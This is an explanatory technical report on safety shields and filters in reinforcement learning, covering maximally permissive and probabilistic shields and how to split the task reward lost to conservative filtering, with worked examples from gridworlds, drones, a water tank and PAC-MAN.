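# Permissiveness of shields and the task reward lost to conservative safety filters

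## What a safety filter blocks and how lost reward is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield, or safety filter, sits between the agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action it cannot certify as safe. People who work with finite models mostly say "shield", while people who control vehicles and robots in continuous motion mostly say "safety filter". A shield can provide a safety guarantee that training alone does not. It may also block harmless actions, which may make the agent take a longer route, learn more slowly or come to a halt.

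### The agent, the requirement and the filter

A delivery robot carries a parcel along a town's pavements. Its state consists of its position, its speed and the people around it. It can turn, roll on or brake, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r for each step. A policy picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the sum of the rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent, here the robot, looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

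Nothing in that definition protects pedestrians, so the designer has to add a safety requirement. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, require that the agent never enter a set of failure states, with probability exactly 1. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, also consider a looser requirement, that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stay at or below some threshold. Under the strict version, the robot may not take even a one-in-a-million risk of a collision.

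A safety filter can act before or after the robot chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the robot a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the robot's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the permitted list of a pre-shield, and adding a rule for choosing replacements turns a pre-shield into a post-shield.

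Two filters that block exactly the same actions can still leave the agent with different rewards, because they may replace a blocked action with different safe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a basic post-shield that substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action, and a refined version in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. For continuous control, *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) compares a filter that switches abruptly to its own safe control at the boundary of the safe region with one that picks the safe control closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion.

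A filter has to look further ahead than the next step to judge an action. If a robot is rolling towards a busy crossing too fast for its brakes to stop it in time, a collision is already unavoidable, even though the robot has not yet hit anyone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the safety constraints, from the safe set, the part of the constraint set where the controller can keep meeting those constraints forever. The filter keeps the system inside the safe set.

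Alshiekh and colleagues work out a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. If no water flows out during that time, opening the valve can add up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A designer can also penalize the robot for each collision instead of using a blocking component. The robot then learns to avoid collisions because they lower its return, which produces a penalty-trained policy. Constrained learning is similar, but it counts violations separately from the reward and gives the agent a cost budget, an expected amount of violation per episode that it should not exceed. Neither method rules out a collision on a particular trip. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview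 article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes this point about penalties, and Oh and colleagues make it about budgets.

### Permissive and conservative filters

A filter that never lets a robot leave the depot keeps it safe but also stops it from doing its task. Designers therefore also want the filter to interfere as little as possible, and Heck and colleagues define this precisely. A shield allows a policy if it leaves all of that policy's choices unchanged. The shield is safe if every policy is safe once the shield is applied, and maximally permissive if it allows every safe policy. Control engineers call a maximally permissive shield least restrictive or minimally interfering.

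One shield is more permissive than another if it allows every policy the other allows and at least one more. Many pairs of shields can't be ranked this way. If one shield blocks the park and allows the riverside path, and another does the reverse, neither is more permissive, but the robot may lose far more reward under one than under the other.

Oh and colleagues call an action safe if every state it may lead to lies in the largest safe set, which contains all the others. Their "perfect" filter leaves each safe action alone and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. A filter that guards a smaller set is conservative, meaning it blocks some safe actions. Smaller sets are common in practice. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on spacecraft-style rotation control, treats the largest set as a theoretical limit that is often hard to compute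 exactly. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the classical computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

A filter can assess safety only against its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are minimally interfering, but the proof covers every environment that fits a coarse abstraction of the real one. Each action the shield blocks could end in a violation in some environment consistent with the observations so far, but that environment may not be the actual one. For example, in a house where a tap always runs at 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would bring the tank to 98 at most, but the shield still blocks it. The shield is therefore conservative for that house, even though it is maximally permissive relative to its model.

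*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists permissiveness among the characteristics of shields because they do not hinder safe actions, but it also warns that a worst-case view of the environment may be overly conservative. These statements are compatible because the first is about the model and the second is about the real world.

### Supervisory control

The requirement to interfere as little as possible comes from supervisory control theory, which is older than shielded learning. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) sets out the theory for systems whose behavior is a sequence of events, such as a production line or a communication network. A supervisor observes the events and disables some of those that could come next. It cannot disable events that the theory calls uncontrollable, such as the breakdown of a machine or the loss of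 a data packet.

The designer specifies which sequences of events are legal. The supervisor cannot safely allow some legal sequences, because an uncontrollable event could turn them into illegal ones. A set of sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem of finding a supervisor to finding the largest controllable subset of the legal sequences. A supervisor that enforces this subset disables events only when necessary to prevent illegal sequences.

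Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field, recall that disabling every controllable event could often solve the formal problem trivially. The goal is therefore the largest controlled behaviour that the specification permits. A unique largest behaviour exists because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. Wonham and colleagues add that uniqueness can fail when the supervisor observes only some of the events.

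Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is one-way and can be used by only one of the animals, and the supervisor can lock every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor at first lets either animal leave its room. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor locks the mouse in and lets the cat use the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays locked in, and the mouse may use only the three rooms from which it can return. This confinement is necessary because less locking would violate one of the two requirements.

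*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places shields within this framework, with the shield as the supervisor and the learning agent below it. The maze has no reward and its only objective is freedom of movement, whereas a learning agent benefits from freedom only where it increases reward. A filter may block thousands of safe actions without reducing reward if the best safe policy uses none of them, but it may ruin the task by blocking a single action if that action is the only safe way to the goal. The number of blocked actions therefore does not measure how much reward is lost.

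### Splitting the loss

Suppose the delivery robot can reach its customer by three routes. The short one crosses a crowded market. The middle one runs along a row of parked cars. A fence there keeps anyone from stepping out in front of the robot, but the filter's map does not show the fence. The long one goes round the town on an empty path. The safety requirement is that the robot never collide with anyone.

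| Route | Task reward | Collision risk | Filter can certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 5% | no |
| Middle | 8 | none | no |
| Long | 5 | none | yes |

Task reward is the reward for deliveries alone, with no deduction for collisions. After training under the filter, the robot averages 4.5. The best policy without any restriction earns 10, so the loss is 5.5, but this difference alone doesn't show what caused it.

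The split used from here on is this report's own accounting, not a measure from the literature. It needs four numbers: U, the task reward of the best unconstrained policy; S, that of the best safe policy; F, that of the best policy the agent can carry out under the filter; and L, what the learner in fact earns. Then

U − L = (U − S) + (S − F) + (F − L),

and for the robot

10 − 4.5 = (10 − 8) + (8 − 5) + (5 − 4.5) = 2 + 3 + 0.5.

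The 2 is the reward lost to the safety requirement itself. No filter can recover it, because any policy that earns more than 8 must sometimes use the market. The 3 is the reward lost to blocking safe actions, and this loss would disappear if the map showed the fence. The remaining 0.5 is lost to imperfect learning, because the robot still takes some wrong turns on the only route open to it. This last loss can vary while the filter stays the same. In one grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded agent found the optimal path when it ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrected ones. Under the same safety specification, agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties, settled on worse paths.

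Changing the requirement changes how much of the lost reward is due to the requirement and how much is due to the filter. If the town tolerated a collision risk of 5%, the short route would count as safe and S would rise to 10. The requirement would then cause no loss, and the same filter, blocking the same streets, would be responsible for a loss of 5. This also explains why, as Heck and colleagues remark, a zero-risk shield can be maximally permissive and still block most actions. If almost every action carries some tiny risk, a zero-risk requirement forbids almost everything, and the loss is due to the requirement.

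The blocking cost S − F cannot be negative if the filter enforces the requirement, because every policy it allows is then safe. Some filters do not enforce it. For example, a filter with a faulty map might let the robot through the market, in which case F is 10, S is still 8, and the blocking cost is −2. A blocking cost of zero may therefore mean only that the filter allows unsafe policies.

Experimenters seldom know U or S. They usually compare an agent trained with the filter to one trained without it, which measures a different quantity. Suppose an unfiltered robot with the same amount of training averages 9, because it also takes wrong turns. The measured gap is then 4.5 instead of 5.5. It could shrink further if the filter speeds up learning, as it often does, by keeping the agent from exploring dangerous states. The gap between two learners can therefore be small even when blocking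 actions loses a sizeable amount of reward.

### Task reward and reported return

A more serious problem is that many published returns include a penalty for each violation or come from episodes that end at the first violation. A shield can raise such a return without raising task reward.

Suppose the designer fines the robot 120 for each collision. A robot that keeps to the market route now shows an average return of 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 4, while the filtered robot on the long route shows 4.5. On a chart the filter has improved matters by 0.5, although the task reward has dropped from 10 to 4.5. (With enough training an unfiltered robot would respond to so heavy a fine by moving to the middle route, but learning curves also show the time before it gets there.)

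Ending the episode at a collision has a similar effect, even without a fine. Suppose an episode has up to 20 trips and stops at the first collision, with no pay for that trip. On the market route, the robot completes about 12.2 trips on average and collects about 122, compared with 200 for 20 completed trips. A filter that allowed only the middle route would let the robot finish all 20 trips and collect 160. The filter would raise the reported return by about 38, even though it lowers the pay per completed trip from 10 to 8.

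It is common to penalize violations in the reward or to end episodes when they occur. Alshiekh and colleagues penalize violations in their grid worlds, and in their driving task a crash brings a penalty and a restart. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded agents have negative rewards, as expected when only they can incur the violation penalty. In the drone demonstrations of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a reward at the goal, a penalty for violations and a small penalty for every step. The baselines that Oh and colleagues use include an unfiltered agent whose episodes end at a violation, and they explain that the loss of future reward is meant to encourage safe behaviour. Designers who care about collisions have good reason to include them in the score, but a gain in such a score does not show that the filter left the task reward intact.

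A reward curve alone can also make an unsafe agent look successful. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a small grid world with slippery ground beside lava, an unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

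## A grid world with an adversary: the maximally permissive shield

The strictest safety requirement is that the agent never enter an unsafe state. For a model with finitely many states, a computer can work out a shield that meets this requirement and is maximally permissive. The method treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. That assumption makes the proof short, but it can also make the shield reduce the agent's task reward.

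### Solving the safety game

The designer sets up a safety game between the agent and its environment. In every state the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state, and otherwise the environment wins. Probabilities don't matter in this game, so a rare outcome counts as much as a likely one.

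The computation works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Go through the unmarked states. If each of the agent's actions in a state has at least one possible outcome in a dangerous state, mark that state as dangerous too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. In each state that remains, permit an action if all its possible outcomes also remain, and block it otherwise.

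The loop must end because there are finitely many states to mark. The unmarked states form the largest safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone flying among buildings while wind pushes it off course. The first pass marks a cell beside a building, because the wind can drive the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The second pass marks cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and the third marks those from which it needs three.

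The computation grows linearly with the size of the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) bounds it by the number of states times the number of actions, and *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) by the number of edges in the game graph. The main obstacle is the number of states, so designers leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's delivery location. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states.

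Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two smaller machines, one that tracks the requirement and one that roughly describes what the environment can do. For their hot-water tank, the game has 602 states, most of them safe. Suppose the valve has been open for the required three seconds and the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres. If the agent closes the valve now, it must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 1 litre may flow out each second. The shield blocks closing the valve because the level could then drop below 1 litre, which counts as a violation in the model.

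### A corridor with gusts

A corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, is small enough to show the whole computation. Cell 5 is a stairwell that the robot must never enter. In each step, the robot moves one cell left, stays, or moves one cell right, and then a gust pushes it 0 or 1 cell towards the stairwell. A wall blocks any move left from cell 0.

The first pass looks for cells in which every action can end in cell 5. Cell 4 is the only serious candidate. Staying there can end in cell 5, and moving right always does. But moving left takes the robot to cell 3, and a gust can push it no farther than cell 4. So the pass marks nothing, and cells 0 to 4 form the largest safe set. The table lists where each action can lead.

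| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 (blocked) |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 (blocked) | 5 (blocked) |

The shield blocks three of the 15 state-action pairs. As a result, the robot can enter cell 4 only if a gust carries it there, and it must then go left immediately.

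The robot in this corridor can reverse instantly, so only the stairwell is dangerous. Vehicles can't do that. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies a car on a straight road between two walls, with a disturbance that is always weaker than the car's largest move. If the road is wide enough, the car can stay off the walls from any position between them. Once the requirement also limits acceleration, some positions near a wall become dangerous at high speed because the car can't brake in time.

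The corridor shows the same effect without gusts if the robot can move up to two cells per step and change its speed by at most one cell per step. A robot that has just jumped from cell 2 to cell 4 must then move at least one more cell, into the stairwell. The shield must block the jump, but it can permit a slow step from 3 to 4. To distinguish these two arrivals in cell 4, it needs the robot's previous position as well as its current one. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, a shield that limits acceleration needs the last two positions, and one that limits jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) needs the last three.

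### Why the shield is safe and maximally permissive

The unmarked states form a set W, which contains no unsafe states because the computation marked all of those at the start. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, since the computation would otherwise have marked it too. Every permitted action leads back into W whatever the environment does. A run that starts in W therefore stays there forever, and the agent always has a permitted action.

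The shield is maximally permissive because it blocks only actions that no safe policy takes. Suppose it blocks action a in some state s of W. Then a has a possible outcome t outside W, which the computation marked on some pass n, where n = 0 stands for the unsafe states themselves. From t, the environment can force a violation within n steps. If n = 0, the violation has already happened. Otherwise, each action the agent can take in t has a possible outcome that the computation marked on an earlier pass. The environment picks that outcome and does the same again from there, so the pass number falls with every step until it reaches 0. Any policy that takes a in s can therefore end in a violation, so no safe policy takes it.

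If the model lists exactly the outcomes that can occur, the shield leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so F equals S and the blocking cost is zero.

This argument assumes an opponent, whereas a learning agent usually faces chance. Alshiekh and colleagues extend it to chance by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment in which every outcome the model allows has positive probability. If a violation needs n unlucky outcomes in a row, each with probability at least p, it happens with probability at least pⁿ, which may be very small but is not zero. So when the permitted risk is exactly zero, an action that is unsafe against an opponent is also unsafe against chance. Heck and colleagues state this result directly for Markov decision processes.

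The idea of a largest winning strategy is older than shielded learning. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, prove that in a safety game the rule "stay in the winning region" allows everything that any winning strategy allows and needs no memory of earlier moves. They also prove that essentially only safety games have a largest winning strategy. A game in which the player must eventually reach a goal has none, because a strategy that permits every finite delay also permits waiting forever.

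### Combining safe choices freely

The rule needs no memory because whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state, not on how the robot got there. Safe choices from different policies can therefore be combined. If one safe policy moves right in cell 2 and another stays in cell 3, a third policy can do both and still be safe, since each choice on its own keeps the robot in W.

In the corridor, 243 policies assign one fixed move to each of the five safe cells. The shield allows three moves in each of cells 0, 1 and 2, two in cell 3 and one in cell 4, so it allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 54 of the 243 policies. These are exactly the policies that are safe from every starting cell.

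Heck and colleagues show why this matters for any shield. A shield that allows two policies cannot intervene while a run is consistent with either of them, so it must also allow policies that follow the first on some runs and the second on others. This is harmless under a zero-risk requirement, because mixing safe policies produces only safe policies. Once the designer accepts some risk, however, a mixture may exceed the allowance, since the two policies may each use all of it in different places.

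### What the model leaves out or exaggerates

The proof guarantees that the shield blocks nothing unnecessarily, but only within the model. Suppose a parcel lies in cell 4 and the robot stands in cell 3. In reality, a gust comes in one step out of a hundred. Without a shield, the robot could step right and get the parcel immediately, with a 1% chance of falling down the stairs. The shielded robot has to wait in cell 3 until a gust carries it to cell 4, which takes 100 steps on average.

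The zero-risk requirement causes the delay, because every safe policy has to wait for a gust. But if someone has fitted a door that keeps out all wind and nobody has updated the model, the shield blocks the step to cell 4 even though it is now safe. The best safe policy collects the parcel immediately, while the shielded robot waits for a gust that never comes and loses the parcel's entire reward.

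A coarse model can do similar harm even if it models the wind correctly. Suppose gusts again come in one step out of a hundred, the shield's sensor can't tell cell 3 from cell 4, and the shield keeps no record of earlier moves. The shield now has to forbid in cell 3 everything it forbids in cell 4, including staying put. This adds only one blocked pair to the previous three, but the robot can no longer wait next to the parcel. It has to go back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and a gust can carry it into cell 4 only on the steps from 2 to 3. The average wait from cell 3 rises from 100 steps to about 201. This time the extra delay is a blocking cost, because a better sensor would remove it without adding risk.

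Assuming too much wind is even worse. If the model allows gusts of up to two cells, the first pass marks cell 4, because a robot there can end up in the stairwell even if it moves left. The next four passes mark cells 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, which leaves no safe state, so no shield exists. This is true even if a two-cell gust comes only once in a million steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

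Alternatively, the designer can leave the rare gust out of the model. The shield then exists again and blocks only three pairs, but its guarantee no longer covers the two-cell gust. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the game moves to what they call a paradise state, from which the agent always wins. The shield therefore guarantees nothing once the environment breaks the model's assumptions. A designer who wants a permissive shield under a zero-risk requirement has to decide, without help from the proof, which events are rare enough to ignore.

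### Experiments with grids, a car and a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on several tasks and published the results as learning curves, without a table of final rewards. The episode counts below come from the plot axes in the 2018 conference version. The comparisons of speed and reward follow the researchers' descriptions of the curves.

| Task | Episodes plotted | Learning with the shield | Reward at the end |
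|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | 100 | faster | same maximum with and without the shield |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 100 | faster | best with three ranked actions and no penalty |
| Car driving round a block | 150 | faster | unshielded car still crashing |
| Hot-water tank | 1,000 | much faster | optimal with and without the shield |
| Pac-Man maze | 150 | succeeds from the first episode | shielded agent always clears the maze |

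In both grid worlds the robot has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. In the larger one it must also avoid another agent that circles the centre. A longer version of the paper adds four bombs to the smaller grid, and the robot may not stand on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing each shield took at most about two seconds.

The models matched these grids exactly, so the theorem applies in full and blocking can't have cost any reward.

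Part of the speedup comes from the agent learning about more than one action in a single step. When the shield rejects an action, the agent updates its estimates of both that action and its replacement. With three ranked actions, it can learn about as many as four.

The longer version also compares the shield with a heavy penalty in the smaller grid. An unshielded robot with the usual penalty reached the same maximum reward as the shielded one, but one with a large penalty did not. The large penalty may have made the robot too cautious. But the plotted reward includes the penalties, so a few remaining crashes could also have caused the lower reward.

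The shield's model was much coarser for the car. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees. Eight sensors around it detect any wall closer than 60 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets less than 25 pixels closer while turning. A shield that relies on the 60-pixel signal therefore probably intervenes well before it has to. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, so we can't tell from the experiment how much reward was lost to that extra margin.

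The water tank allows a better comparison. The tank's energy use depended on the water level and had several local minima, where a learner could get stuck. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, were each tested with and without the shield. All four learners reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones did so much faster. The shield's worst-case limit on opening the valve apparently caused no loss of reward, because the best policy stayed within that limit.

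In the longer version, the team also put a shield on an agent that played the Atari game *Seaquest* from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The violations stopped, and the agent's performance stayed the same.

### Two drones

In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent flies a drone across a grid to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model treats the second drone as an adversary trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee holds however that drone actually flies.

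This demonstration uses a pre-shield. The agent learns with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, modified to accept a list of forbidden actions. The researchers trained agents with and without the shield and averaged the results over five runs.

The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and ended with a similar expected reward. The shielded agent never collided and, according to the article, "converges in a fraction of the time" because the shield handles the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone, from the start. These results also come from curves, and the article describes the final rewards as similar without giving figures. The plots extend to about 120,000 time steps, and the axis for accumulated violations goes up to 1,500, which gives a rough idea of how often the unshielded agent collided while learning.

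The collision penalty exaggerates the shielded agent's lead in reward during training, but much less so by the end, when the unshielded agent has learned to avoid collisions and the score mainly reflects whether and how quickly the drone arrives. The similar final rewards are therefore reasonable evidence that a worst-case shield reduced task reward only slightly on this map. There must have been a route that kept clear of even a hostile drone without being much longer. On a map where the only way to the target was through a narrow gap, a hostile drone could wait there, and the same shield would keep the agent from ever delivering its package.

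## A drone in wind and PAC-MAN: shields that accept some risk

In the corridor, no worst-case shield exists once the model includes the rare two-cell gust. A probabilistic shield keeps the gust in the model along with its probability, and blocks an action only if the risk exceeds a threshold the designer chooses. That threshold can change which routes are open to the agent and how much reward it earns.

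### Computing the risk of an action

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps after taking it, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can from the next step on. The risk therefore includes only the danger that the action makes unavoidable.

A computer works out the risks for one remaining step, then for two, and so on up to h. Let rₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe, and r₀(s) equals 0 for every other state. The risk of action a in a state that is not unsafe is then

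Rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · rₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and rₕ(s) is the smallest of these risks over all actions. The work grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

Suppose that in the corridor a one-cell gust comes once in a hundred steps and a two-cell gust once in a million. With a horizon of 20 steps, the risks in the two cells nearest the stairwell are roughly these:

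| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 4 | 1 in a million | 1% | 100% |

Going left from cell 3 is so safe because the robot would have to meet two of the rare gusts before it could fall. A shield that permits risks of up to 1 in 100,000 blocks three state-action pairs, the same three as the worst-case shield for one-cell gusts. So a shield exists again, even with two-cell gusts included. If the designer raises the limit to 2%, the shield blocks only the move right from cell 4. The robot in cell 3 can then fetch the parcel from cell 4 immediately, at a risk of about 1%, instead of waiting for a gust.

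Many tasks need a finite horizon because a small risk that recurs forever becomes nearly certain to happen. With no time limit, a probabilistic shield could end up almost as strict as a worst-case one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes as the horizon. A short horizon also limits how far errors in an imperfect model build up, but the shield misses any danger that takes longer to develop.

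### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute rule permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold ε, but some states may have no such action. If a gust has pushed a drone close to a wall, every action may have a risk of at least 10%, so a threshold of 5% blocks them all. The designer has to add a fallback for these states, which can be a fixed action such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Two recent papers, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also permit actions whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest available risk. If the lowest risk is 10% and κ is 2 percentage points, the drone can take any action with a risk of up to 12%.

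Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative rule instead. Their shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk available in that state),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.01 and another has a risk of 0.05. The riskier one passes only if 0.05δ ≤ 0.01, which means that δ is at most 0.2. In general, the rule permits risks of up to 1/δ times the lowest one. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A higher δ is therefore stricter, whereas a higher ε is more permissive.

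The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. The table compares the two rules for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2.

| Lowest risk in the state | Absolute rule permits risks up to | Relative rule permits risks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | none (fallback needed) | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | none (fallback needed) | 1 |

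The top row matters most for lost reward. If some action has zero risk, the rule allows only actions whose risk times δ is at most 0, so any positive δ blocks every risky action, however small its risk. In the corridor with one-cell gusts only, the robot can always go left at no risk. A relative shield therefore matches the worst-case shield whether δ is 0.9 or 0.001, and the robot still waits 100 steps for its parcel.

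Very small risks cause a similar problem, because the relative rule can be very conservative when the agent is nearly safe. With the rare two-cell gust in the model, staying in cell 3 has a risk of one in a million, which most people would accept. But going left is about a million times safer, so a relative shield with δ = 0.2 blocks staying. The same thing happens in cells 2 and 1, so the shield forces the robot back to the wall at cell 0 and keeps it there. The rule can also block nothing when the agent is in serious danger. If the safest action has a 30% risk, the same shield permits even an action that is certain to end in a violation.

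Both rules apply to one action at a time, so they don't limit the total risk of a run. Heck and colleagues point out this weakness in the relative rule and also describe its δ as hard to tune.

### A drone between buildings

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a demonstration in which only the absolute threshold changes. A drone delivers a package across a grid with buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5% probability of displacing the drone in that direction. The researchers computed pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and also trained an agent without a shield.

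| Shield | Route learned | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | lower than with 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 | between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | highest, together with 0.03 |
| ε = 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | highest, together with 0.05 |
| ε = 0 | all the way round the building | lower than with 0.03 or 0.05 |

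Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The agents allowed some risk also learned faster than the unshielded agent and the agent with the zero-risk shield. The article plots the rewards as curves but gives no final figures.

A small extra distance from the walls may be enough because the probabilities of successive pushes multiply. If one push can drive the drone into a wall, the risk is at least 5%, above a 3% threshold. If it takes two pushes in a row, the probability falls to 0.25%, and for three it is about 1 in 8,000. A shield with a 3% threshold can therefore leave most of the passage open, while a zero-risk shield must also keep the drone away from positions where three pushes in a row would cause a crash. In a passage only a few cells wide, that may leave no room to fly.

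The lower reward under the zero-risk shield is good evidence that the shield reduced task reward. The researchers used a reward function similar to that of their two-drone demonstration, which penalized each violation and, slightly, each step. Collision penalties can only have lowered the scores of the agents that took risks, yet those agents still scored higher. The longer route must therefore have reduced the cautious drone's reward more than collisions reduced the others', and the gap in task reward is probably even larger than the gap between the curves.

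If the drone must never crash and the shield's model matches the simulated wind, this loss comes from the safety requirement. If the operator would accept the small risk of flying between the buildings, the loss comes from the shield blocking that route.

The unshielded agent flew the shortest route, so it should have had the smallest total step penalty. Its lower reward probably came from collisions, so the curves don't show that the shielded agents got more reward from deliveries alone.

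Raising the threshold from 3% to 5% did not change the kind of route. A looser threshold increases reward only if it allows a better path, and the 3% threshold already allowed the route through the passage.

### Lava and a patrolling adversary

Pranger and Könighofer compare smaller thresholds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their MiniGridSafe is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile agents. It generates the shield's model automatically from the grid. In one of these worlds, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and has a 10% probability of slipping north or south, depending on how the tile tilts. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. They trained shielded agents with absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, as well as agents without a shield, and averaged five runs of each.

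Both shields kept the agent some distance from the lava and led to high reward early in training with only a few violations. Tightening the threshold tenfold apparently did little harm. But the scoring the paper describes for this grid has no penalty per step, so a detour around the lava would lower the score only slightly, if at all. A delivery company that paid for every minute of travel might see a clear difference between the two shields.

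In the other world, the agent does lose points for taking time, 0.01 per step. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 if an adversary catches it. The adversary patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model assumes it could make the most harmful moves possible, and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoid the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well, and its reward stayed low.

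An agent captured on the way to the goal loses 2 points in total, from the penalty and the missed reward, which is the same as it would lose by taking 200 extra steps. A shield can therefore force a long detour and still improve the score. The experiment has no shield with a threshold between 0 and 1, so we can't tell how much reward the agent would have gained by accepting a little risk.

### PAC-MAN

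In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the title character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Jansen and colleagues used the game to test their relative shield. They counted the ghosts' moves in small mazes, grouped by PAC-MAN's direction from the ghost and whether it was near or far. They turned these counts into probabilities and used them to model the ghosts in larger mazes. Leaving the dots out of the shield's model reduces the number of states for one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ to 10¹².

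The agent earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. It earns 500 points for eating all the dots and loses 500 for being caught, and either event ends the episode. The table gives averages over the 300 episodes of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
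| 17×6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shielded agent scored far higher in every maze, but the capture penalty accounts for much of the difference. Every episode ends in a win or a capture, so the win rate determines the average penalty. In the smallest maze, the penalty averaged about 480 points per episode without the shield and 80 with it. Excluding the penalty, the scores would be about 120 and 615, respectively, and the gap would shrink from 895 points to 495.

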